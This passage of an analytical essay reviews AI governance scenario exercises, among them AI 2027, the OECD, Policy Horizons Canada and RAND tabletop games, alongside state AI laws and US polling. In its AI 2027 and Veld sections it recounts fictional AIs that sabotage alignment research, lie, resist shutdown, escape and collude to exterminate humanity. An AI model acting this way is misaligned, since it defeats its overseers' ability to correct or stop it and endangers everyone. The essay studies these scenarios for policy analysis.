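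Other scenarios reduce government to a treaty that either exists or doesn't. The Centre for Future Generations uses nine factors, and the one about regulation is whether at least 20 countries accept binding limits. A treaty with no inspectors counts the same as one with thousands. Yet the Centre recommends policy processes that can adapt quickly and much deeper technical expertise throughout government. That is probably good advice, but its scenarios can't show how much difference it would make, because none of the nine factors measures expertise or speed.

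The OECD (2024) came closer in an earlier exercise, published before the period that the comparison table covers. Its four scenarios vary global AI governance along two axes, one for safety and responsibility and the other for inclusion and access. One future achieves both, two achieve one at the expense of the other, and the worst achieves neither. Each axis combines what the governance system prioritises with what it delivers, so a system that prioritised safety but had no inspectors could land in the same quadrant as a competent one that gave safety little priority.

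The last method is to assume that officials act quickly and competently once they decide. In *AI 2027*, for instance, a small committee's decision is enough to slow the leading company. This is convenient in a story, because a decision makes a better branch point than eighteen months of recruitment and litigation. The World Economic Forum's Stalled Progress scenario is a rare exception, because its governments can't afford to carry out their labour policies.

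### Staff, legal powers, speed and enforcement

To vary state capacity, authors would have to describe a weak and a strong state in terms that a reader could recognise. One possible version has four parts:

| Part | In a weak state | In a strong state |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Officials rely on the developer's account of its own model | Officials test the model themselves |
| Legal powers | Officials can publish guidance and keep inventories | Officials can demand documents, impose fines and halt a release |
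| Speed | Ministers argue about whether an incident is a crisis | Agreed triggers start the response |
| Enforcement | Nobody checks whether companies follow the rules | Inspectors check, and courts uphold the penalties |

Governments already differ on all four. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) argues that pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials give up financial interests leave the federal government uncompetitive with industry for staff. He wants Congress to fund a "U.S. Tech Force", create a part-time reserve and let agencies hire AI experts under a special authority. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that the federal government is adopting AI more slowly than the private sector. If the gap grows, officials could end up supervising companies whose tools are far better than their own.

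*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which draws on interviews with people involved in governing AI in North Carolina, reports that the state's executive branch could set up inventories of AI systems and oversight teams by itself. But public enforcement and a right for individuals to sue require the state legislature, where two bills with enforcement provisions are still in committee.

Funding and staff are also short. One interviewee described the staff who had to implement the commitments as overwhelmed, and said the state had paced some commitments because they needed "too much effort and human capacity". A planning document says the state will have to realign existing funding.

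The researchers also consider a less charitable reading, that this kind of governance is symbolic and serves growth or the companies that sell the systems. The same inventory could therefore come from weak political will, weak legal powers or a lack of staff. A scenario author who gives the state a single score can't distinguish these causes, which need different remedies.

### Crisis games with real officials

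Tabletop exercises test state capacity more directly than written scenarios, because players have to act through the government they have. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one game from the RAND series mentioned earlier, set 12 to 18 months ahead. The designers told players to assume that technology, geopolitics and the general tone of American politics were much as they are today. The game therefore comes close to explicitly holding state capacity constant, but it does so at the actual level.

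The scenario starts with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players, who act as the president's national security advisers, learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide. Four groups played the scenario over two months starting in spring 2025.

All four groups wanted to shut down the affected systems but thought the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or which infrastructure to disconnect first. They also wanted to analyse the AI agents quickly, and many noted that the people who could do this worked mostly for private companies.

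However, the game does not simulate how orders are carried out. Players recommend a course of action to the president, and the next turn follows a scenario the team wrote beforehand. An order that would take agencies a month to carry out therefore looks as good as one that would take an hour.

The groups also differed greatly in experience. All 11 players in one session were current or former officials, while in another only one of 12 was, and nine were junior analysts. Comparing these two sessions would give only a very rough idea of how much experienced officials matter, since each group played once and the team adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

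European officials had similar trouble. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. Players acted as the cabinet of a government that had publicly backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and opposing a company the state had funded.

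Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They could not independently assess the model, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. These weaknesses in staff, speed and legal powers appeared in three of Europe's better-resourced states.

The second turn of this game comes closest to varying a state's powers. An open-weight competitor appears with FlowGPT's abilities and few safeguards, and the cabinet loses its leverage over FlowGPT's developer. But the crisis gets worse at the same time, so the effect of losing leverage can't be separated from the effect of a worse crisis. A better test would run the same crisis twice, once with a cabinet that has its own evaluation unit and agreed thresholds, and once with a cabinet that has neither.

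Preparation of this kind may matter even if governments act only after a disaster. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to nuclear safety norms, the 2007–08 financial crisis to new banking rules, and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks to stronger national cyber authorities. They find that such responses work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist, and treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

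This evidence is limited because people remember the crises that changed the rules, and a handful of famous cases can't show how often a crisis changes nothing. Still, if Wilkinson and colleagues are right, a scenario in which an AI accident leads straight to a sound treaty assumes that a state had prepared for it.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Three American states now have laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares all three, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes the Illinois audits. The laws centre on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it tests for dangers and limits them. The last column below shows what each law would require officials to do if they took it seriously.

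| Law | Timing | What developers must do | What officials must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Read the documents and notice what is missing |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Assess an incident within days and impose fines |
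| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Meet similar duties and undergo an annual independent audit | Judge whether the auditors are competent and independent |

The California and New York laws mainly improve the state's ability to get information. Illinois is the first state to add a way to verify that information, through outside auditors. The states' power to compel developers is weaker. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. None of the duties in the table would let officials halt a release.

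The laws are also slow compared with the technology. The first audits under the Illinois law will come at least 17 months after its signing in July 2026. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, as in the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, it will grow more than fivefold in that time.

Passing a law is good evidence that a government wants to regulate AI, but weak evidence that it can. Better evidence of that ability would be officials sending back a safety framework or acting on an incident report.

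The federal government meanwhile pulled in the other direction, though not steadily:

- In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, aimed to shield industry from hard regulation. An executive order in December aimed to stop individual states from regulating AI.
- On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026).
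- On 4 October, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. The Washington Examiner covered this in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026).
- In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026).
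- On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

The rule on remote access to American chips, described earlier, took effect on the day of that last speech. The administration was therefore opposing robust regulation of AI while requiring licences for data centres in other countries. It can regulate chips, and does so when it wants to hold back China.

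An exercise that gives "the US government" a single setting can't represent this or the conflict between Washington and the states. One of the North Carolina interviewees pointed out that a state law has to survive legal challenges, including federal ones, so the three laws above may not remain in force.

According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the EU has also moved from safety towards competitiveness, and the British government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment. In less than two years, governments facing the same technology have added duties, blocked them, postponed them and reversed course. This much variation makes government behaviour a strong candidate for a critical uncertainty.

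### Where the public appears

AI scenarios sometimes include public reactions, but these rarely determine the outcome. In the first UK Government set, the future in which AI disrupts the workforce includes "a strong public backlash". The set has no axis for public opinion, so officials can't compare that future with an otherwise similar one in which people stay calm. The Centre for Future Generations set public backlash aside as an "upstream" factor but included it as an event in one story. In the OECD's four classes of AI progress, public caution is only one of several possible causes of a slowdown.

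The 2026 UK Government scenarios treat public trust as part of their adoption axis, which suggests that people who use AI a lot also approve of it. But in March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. Fifty-five per cent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

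A clerk may use AI all day because the employer expects it and still vote for a candidate who promises to restrain it. Use and approval need separate treatment for the same reason that the UK scenarios separate adoption from job losses.

### Policy Horizons Canada's four futures

Policy Horizons Canada's exercise, published in February 2026, offers the most on everyday experience of AI. Its team condensed 20 insights from an earlier publication after reviewing the literature and talking to officials and AI experts. The exercise uses short descriptions, comics, short stories and invented documents, two of them dated early 2035.

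- In AI Everywhere All at Once, AI systems in schools, cars, homes and stations constantly make decisions about people, and many have come to accept the end of privacy. AI uses far more energy than expected, and Canada's cool climate and clean power attract a wave of investment in data centres.
- In Wired for Connection, people let AI agents run their social lives and form lasting bonds with them. A newly married woman tells her wife that she has been with an AI for three years, and a counsellor helps all three to write a contract. People who refuse to use an agent pay for it socially.
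- In Algorithms in the Shadows, institutions have rushed to use unreliable AI, and victims can hardly find out who is responsible. Landlords reject a woman's rental applications 22 times without explanation. A scoring system has marked her down for night-time visitors, apparently because her brother minds her son while she works.
- In Automation's Ripples and Riptides, AI takes over few jobs entirely but changes most workplaces, often for the worse. Firms adopt AI, abandon it and adopt it again. One company tries to rehire someone it laid off, and a faulty software update stops over a million robots.

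The team does not cover takeoff or rivalry between great powers. The robot shutdown is worldwide and could cost the global economy hundreds of billions, but most of the failures are smaller and more personal, such as a phone blocking its owner's friend after overhearing a complaint. This focus is a strength for a ministry of housing or education, because citizens will write to it about such failures.

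These futures also include more about how the state works than most of the larger exercises do. In one, an invented letter from a car insurer tells a customer that the firm used faulty AI to set premiums from 2025 to 2033, and offers a refund of $8,634.74 in January 2035. The law works in this story, but the refund offer comes ten years after the faulty pricing began.

Among the policy implications, the team imagines a grant-making body swamped by thousands of misleading AI-written applications, and courts tied up by people contesting automated decisions. Forethought urges government to adopt AI so that it can keep up, while Policy Horizons Canada describes institutions that adopted it carelessly and lost the public's trust. AI could help one department keep up and cost another the public's trust, perhaps within the same government. Whether AI strengthens public administration or overloads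 it would make a useful axis for scenarios.

Public opinion differs between futures, but only because AI behaves differently in them. People resign themselves to surveillance in one future and turn to community activism in another. The team notes that a single high-profile failure could damage trust in AI as Chernobyl damaged trust in nuclear energy. Yet voters don't stop or reverse the spread of AI in any future, and the wave of data centres in Canada meets no local opposition.

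### What the polls measure

On two of three questions that pollsters put to Americans at least twice in 2026, answers barely moved.

The two polls on the pace of AI come from different organisations. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found in February that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% and 8% in late September, from a survey of 2,140 adults with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm in September, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked twice about building data centres near people's homes.

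| Share of Americans who | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI is developing too fast | 63% (Pew, February) | 64% (AP-NORC, September) |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (Annenberg, March) | 61% (Annenberg) |

The first row is the least reliable comparison, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's percentages leave almost no room for unsure respondents. Excluding unsure respondents, Pew's 63% would be 75%. The other two rows each come from a single pollster. Annenberg also found that views on regulating AI were essentially unchanged since March.

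A Quinnipiac University poll found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 91% thought it important for the country to set guardrails, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Another 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

When asked what American companies should do, 30% of respondents wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Centre for Future Generations required 70% support for a complete shutdown before it would count a public backlash. Support for a temporary stop is far below that, despite widespread fear for human survival.

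The public worries about more than extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Annenberg's most negative ratings were for AI's effect on privacy, children's safety online and jobs, all of which Policy Horizons Canada covers. A scenario set about superintelligence covers only some of the public's worries, as does one about school cameras.

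*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia also trust their own governments most to regulate AI. An exercise about an international agreement would be wrong about much of the world if it assumed that the public is worried everywhere.

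### Does opinion drive policy or follow events?

The best evidence that public opinion drives policy comes from data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that politicians of both parties across the country had reversed course on them as the projects became unpopular. In Pennsylvania, a July poll found that 56% of voters approved of the governor, Josh Shapiro, but only 24% approved of his handling of data centres. The next month, he announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the nation. He and his Republican opponent each ran advertisements attacking the other's past support for the projects.

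This influence had limits in the same state. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that efforts to include a moratorium on data centres in the state budget had failed. Although 42% of voters said the issue affected their choice for governor, the economy, the cost of living and healthcare ranked higher. When two candidates spend money telling people that data centres are a problem, their campaigns may also create some of the opposition that pollsters then measure.

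Federal policy is harder to explain by public opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump resists a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Slightly fewer than half of Americans call competing with China a highly important aim for AI policy, while about 80% say the same of keeping AI under human control. Even among Republicans, 54% think AI is developing too fast. Two-thirds of the public disapprove of the president's handling of AI, yet in late November he still opposed robust regulation.

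The timing alone doesn't show whether the polls or the leaders of AI companies influenced his change of tone in the autumn. The task force came four days after Quinnipiac published its figure on human survival, but company leaders were calling for a slowdown in the same weeks.

The link may be weak partly because neither party stands to gain much. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. A voter who wants slower AI but trusts neither party to handle it has no obvious way to vote for a slowdown.

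The evidence that public opinion follows events is also mixed. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while AI spread quickly through work and school. It then stayed flat until September, although those months included the security incidents at Anthropic and prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points over roughly the same period. People seem to react more to what gets built near their homes than to news from AI labs, though two or three trends are too few to establish that.

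General worry about AI is steady enough in the United States that scenarios set there can explicitly hold it constant. Its political effect varies, depending on whether people can connect the worry to something near them and to a politician who approved it. An exercise could vary that effect while holding the technology fixed, though other factors would change as a result. If residents block enough data centres, for example, the computing power that most scenarios of fast AI progress assume will not be available.

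Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. Most Americans thus want rules but doubt that the government can enforce them. They might support a strict law and then distrust the agency that runs it, or prefer a ban because it looks simpler to enforce than a licence.

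## How fixed assumptions shape the recommendations

Voters who prefer a ban on AI to a licensing scheme, because they expect officials to run a licence badly, have based a policy choice on an assumption about the state. Recommendations in scenario exercises depend on assumptions in the same way, and a reader can find them in four steps:

1. Write the recommendation as an instruction that names who should do what, and when.
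2. Trace how the action is supposed to produce its benefit, and list everything that must be true along the way.
3. Look up each condition in every future of the exercise.
4. Mark the conditions that never change, and note whether the authors say so.

A scenario exercise can't test a recommendation against changes in a condition it holds fixed. The condition may well be true, but the evidence for it has to come from outside the exercise. People who favour a policy seldom think of the ways it could fail, so it helps to ask what an opponent would say. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, 2025) also suggests writing a detailed story in which a government adopts the policy, because a story has to include steps that an abstract proposal can skip.

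### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* suits this procedure because its team published their reasoning and later graded their own predictions. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the bleak ending first, because it seemed the most plausible, and then a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal its model Agent-2. In March, Agent-3 overtakes the best human programmers. By September, Agent-4 lets OpenBrain make a year's progress in algorithms every week.

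Agent-4 doesn't have the goals that OpenBrain tried to give it, and it secretly plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers grow suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on alignment, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. They write a memo, a whistleblower leaks it to the New York Times, and a public outcry follows. The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether the company can keep using Agent-4.

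In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect its own interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of nearly everyone in power. The United States and China let their AIs direct an arms build-up, and the AIs secretly agree to work together. In mid-2030, the AIs' joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the model down. It then trains less capable models that reason in readable English, and has an aligned one by January 2028. Meanwhile, the president transfers most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. A small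 committee controls superintelligence when it arrives, and most people end up comfortable.

The outcomes are opposites, but the events leading to them are similar:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Leading American company | OpenBrain | OpenBrain |
| Only serious rival | DeepCent, a Chinese company with a misaligned AI | The same |
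| American response when China wants a mutual slowdown in late 2027 | Refuses | Makes no deal |
| Who negotiates the eventual treaty | Mainly the AIs | Mainly the AIs |
| Result | Almost everyone dies | A small group controls superintelligence, under which a US-led world government forms |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. Neither ending shows what a slowdown of several years would do, or what would happen if the two governments reached an agreement before superintelligence existed.

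AI 2027 also doesn't show why the committee would choose one way or the other. It attributes the vote in the slowdown ending to public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment. But the leak, the outcry and the evidence against Agent-4 all come before the branch, so they are the same in both endings. An official who wants to make the better vote more likely therefore learns little about how to do it.

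### What a shutdown needs in order to work

The authors state that *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation", and that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. They do say that slowing down is better than racing. That gives a reader a recommendation to examine: if a company finds signs that its best model is plotting against it, it should stop using the model. For this to work, at least six things must be true:

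| Condition | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers notice the plotting early enough | Yes | Yes |
| Someone has the power to stop the company | Yes | Yes |
| No other American company is close behind | Yes | Yes |
| China does not pull ahead during the slowdown | Untried | Yes |
| The model does not resist | Untried | Yes |
| Researchers can build a trustworthy replacement within months | Untried | Yes |

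None of the conditions is ever shown failing. In the race ending, nobody tries to slow down, so the last three are not tested. In the slowdown ending, all three are met. The shutdown therefore succeeds in the only future where anyone attempts it, and that attempt takes place under favourable circumstances.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, China comes close to pulling ahead. DeepCent has caught up by December 2027, and OpenBrain regains the lead because it now has five times as much computing power. This supports a slowdown by a country with a large reserve of chips, but it isn't evidence for or against a slowdown by a country without one.

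A later AI Futures Project story by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two of the conditions. Two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month, and Agent-4 fights back. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, allies with the Chinese AI, and later escapes to computers around the world. The White House orders OpenBrain to shut it down, but too late to contain it. The story ends with a treaty, after which two misaligned AIs receive three-quarters of outer space and leave Earth to humanity.

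The two changes have opposite effects on the case for the shutdown. Competition makes the shutdown easier to accept, because the United States can use a rival company's model, which proves to be aligned, but Agent-4's resistance makes the shutdown less effective. Veld also made alignment slightly easier, the government more competent, and AI more manipulative, so a reader can't tell how much each change contributed. But he said he held the timeline constant to avoid muddying the analysis.

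Kokotajlo commented that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thought it would probably find some way to resist. This matters because the case for waiting until a model shows signs of plotting assumes that people can still stop it then. If they can't, a company has to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

### Criticisms of the shared assumptions

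#### Pace

*AI 2027* estimates that AI would take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. It considers a pace up to five times faster or slower plausible, which would mean anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Both of its endings use the one-year estimate.

*AI 2027* bases its dates on a forecast that the length of coding tasks AI can complete will double faster and faster. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, objects that a curve of this kind reaches infinity after a fixed time, almost regardless of the data. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, whether AI starts with one-minute tasks or one-hour tasks.

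The authors have since revised their forecasts several times, in both directions:

- At publication in April 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, while the team's model gave December 2028.
- In July 2025, changes to the model pushed its median back by a year and a half. In December, the authors corrected a graph on which they had drawn the curve wrongly.
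- In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder exists once a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- After July 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly again. It estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the story. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after the story's superhuman coder.

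Headlines made the first revisions look like a retreat. *AI Futures Project*, an encyclopaedia article about the group, lists a Guardian report from January 2026 saying that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for the "possible destruction of humanity". By the middle of the year, the forecast had moved most of the way back.

The dates matter less for policy than the speed of takeoff. Veld argues that much of his story would unfold the same way in 2030 or 2035 if takeoff were fast. If takeoff lasted five years, courts, legislatures and foreign governments would have time to act, and a ten-member committee would matter much less. The AI Futures Project later found that very fast takeoffs become less likely once its model accounts for the time needed to train new systems. Kokotajlo still expects a faster takeoff than the model projects, as does Lifland, partly because AI may also speed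 up chip design and production.

The group also found an unstated assumption in its own forecasts. Its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but the authors had hardly considered this, and some had assumed the opposite. They now state that every date assumes AI development goes as fast as technology permits, so a planner shouldn't use these dates as predictions for a world in which companies or governments limit that speed.

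#### One leading company and one rival

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. Veld judged at the start of 2026 that a few companies were competing for the lead, and by November Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on Epoch AI's index. If OpenBrain paused with a competitor only a month behind, the competitor would soon have the same dangerous model, so the pause would need a law or an agreement that covers both companies.

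Competition could also make secrecy harder. OpenBrain's lead lets it keep its best models to itself, and the public learns about Agent-4 only from a leak. Veld expects close competitors to release strong models early because they need revenue and investment. In his story, people see the dangers sooner, after an AI's change to hospital software kills four patients. Rules that force companies to disclose their most capable models are therefore most valuable when one company is far ahead.

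AI 2027's depiction of China as a rival has held up better. The scenario gives China 10% of the world's AI computing power in 2027 and American companies 70%, close to the figures Kahl reports for 2026. It puts the best Chinese lab about six months behind in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project later measured a gap of about seven months.

AI 2027 predicted that the Chinese leadership would merge the country's AI labs into one national project in 2026. The group behind the scenario now calls this prediction "more of a miss", because they would probably have heard of such a merger. In the scenario, the project makes China frightened and organised enough to steal the American model Agent-2. Without it, the United States still has a competitor, but the case for centralising American AI in response is weaker.

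#### The power of a small lead

DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain when the committee votes. In August 2027 OpenBrain's AI makes research 25 times faster, so two months of work equal about 50 months, or more than four years, of ordinary progress in algorithms. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the same lead would equal four months of ordinary progress.

The value of a lead therefore depends on how fast takeoff is. In a slow takeoff, a government could accept a two-month delay for the sake of safety. The story's opponents of a slowdown are right that the lead is precious, but only because takeoff in the story is fast. Both endings are built on the assumption that the lead is precious, so neither can help a reader decide whether it is.

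#### Weak defences

In both endings of AI 2027, China steals OpenBrain's model because the company's security cannot stop a state's spies. Real companies' security may be even weaker than the scenario assumes. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2026 the leading company would be secure against major criminal groups and its own disgruntled employees. The AI Futures Project now doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI meet that standard, because they are not yet secure against AI agents.

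Defences against the AI itself are more controversial. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in AI 2027 becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that a world with AI that can cure most diseases should also be much better at detecting and blocking a new virus. If he is right, governments have good reason to spread defensive technology widely rather than help one friendly project stay ahead.

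His objection is strongest when takeoff is slow, because people need time to install air filters and vaccinate a population. In the race ending, the weapons silently infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them. But the AI waits until 2030, more than two years after superintelligence, and people receive new medicines every week in the meantime. AI 2027 would have to explain why none of those inventions protects anyone. One answer is that people have asked the AI to design their defences too.

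### A forecast read as advice

*AI 2027* reached many more readers than most scenario exercises. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that millions read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025, Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be dominated by Chinese AI.

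Some critics conclude that Washington took the story mainly as a warning about China. Vance's answer is consistent with that, although he might have held this view without reading the story.

In both endings of AI 2027, China steals American technology, and fear of China is the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4. In the happier ending, the president rejects a compromise and chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". The strategy succeeds when pro-democracy protests, secretly helped by AI, bring down the Chinese government. Anyone who treats this ending as a plan could conclude that the United States should centralise its AI industry and beat China.

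AI 2027 states that its goal is predictive accuracy, invites readers to write competing scenarios, and promises recommendations "quite different" from the events of either ending. But a story with one disastrous ending and one pleasant ending encourages readers to copy the pleasant one. A third ending, in which the US and Chinese governments agree on a slowdown in 2027, would have made that mistake much less likely.

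### The plan that came a year later

The AI Futures Project published its recommendations in July 2026 as another story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list.

Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the main measures: the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify; several companies in several countries advance towards superintelligence slowly, instead of racing in secret; and AI companies disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

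Two features that *AI 2027* held fixed have thus changed. There is no longer one dominant company, and the agreement with China comes before superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy even if the audience probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of a recommendation, but the story therefore holds political willingness fixed at a favourable level. Readers can learn what the deal would involve but not how likely the two governments are to sign it.

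The other fixed assumption is technical. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Plan A assumes that the most dangerous progress depends on large data centres and scarce, advanced chips, which inspectors can find. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *AI 2040* argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they published it, inspecting data centres would no longer help. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States has restricted research on military radar.

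Others replied that the plan already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Another participant proposed heavily restricting the supply of chips instead, while letting research on algorithms continue. That alone might gain 15 to 30 years. These people share nearly all their assumptions about the danger of superintelligence, but they recommend different controls because they disagree about whether chips or ideas are the scarcer input.

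### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The best-known opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but argue that companies then have to build useful products from those methods, and that people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them.

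In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and users demand evidence of safety. They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically gives AI power over the world. They expect people to keep control by limiting what AI may do and checking its work, and they think much of human employment will eventually consist of these tasks.

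"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. Against phishing, for example, it favors filters in email systems and browsers over training a model to refuse, since a model that writes an email can't know what the sender intends. It opposes nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful models in a few hands, arguing that this is hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would make society fragile because everyone would depend on a few safeguards.

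The essay describes one future, so by the four-step procedure all its conditions are constant. Resilience works if institutions have years to learn from small failures before they face large ones, and if the harm is small enough for society to survive. Neither condition holds in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder and the first serious failure kills almost everyone.

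Narayanan and Kapoor's advice therefore depends on AI spreading slowly as much as Kokotajlo's depends on a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project challenged the assumption of slow spread in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that doctors and other professionals were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions. Revenue also suggests quick adoption. Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, although the AI Futures Project expects growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold.

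This is good evidence against slow diffusion in general. It is weaker evidence about the dangerous uses that Narayanan and Kapoor care about most, because a company can buy a lot of AI for programming while a hospital still requires a doctor to approve each prescription. A better test would count how many organisations let AI take consequential decisions without human approval, and how quickly that number grows.

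### Where the dispute is about facts and where it is about values

The two teams later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone develops strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that transparency and audits are useful, and that governments should learn much more about what AI companies are doing.

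Most of the dispute is therefore about factual questions on which the two sides make opposite fixed assumptions. If Narayanan and Kapoor came to expect strong AGI within two years, they would have to reconsider their opposition to exceptional measures. If Kokotajlo came to expect a takeoff lasting decades, he would have much less reason to want an emergency treaty. The dispute over restricting models also depends on whether defences can keep up with what people do with a powerful model. Restrictions do more harm than good if defences can keep up, but resilience would come too late if one release could cause a catastrophe that no defence would stop.

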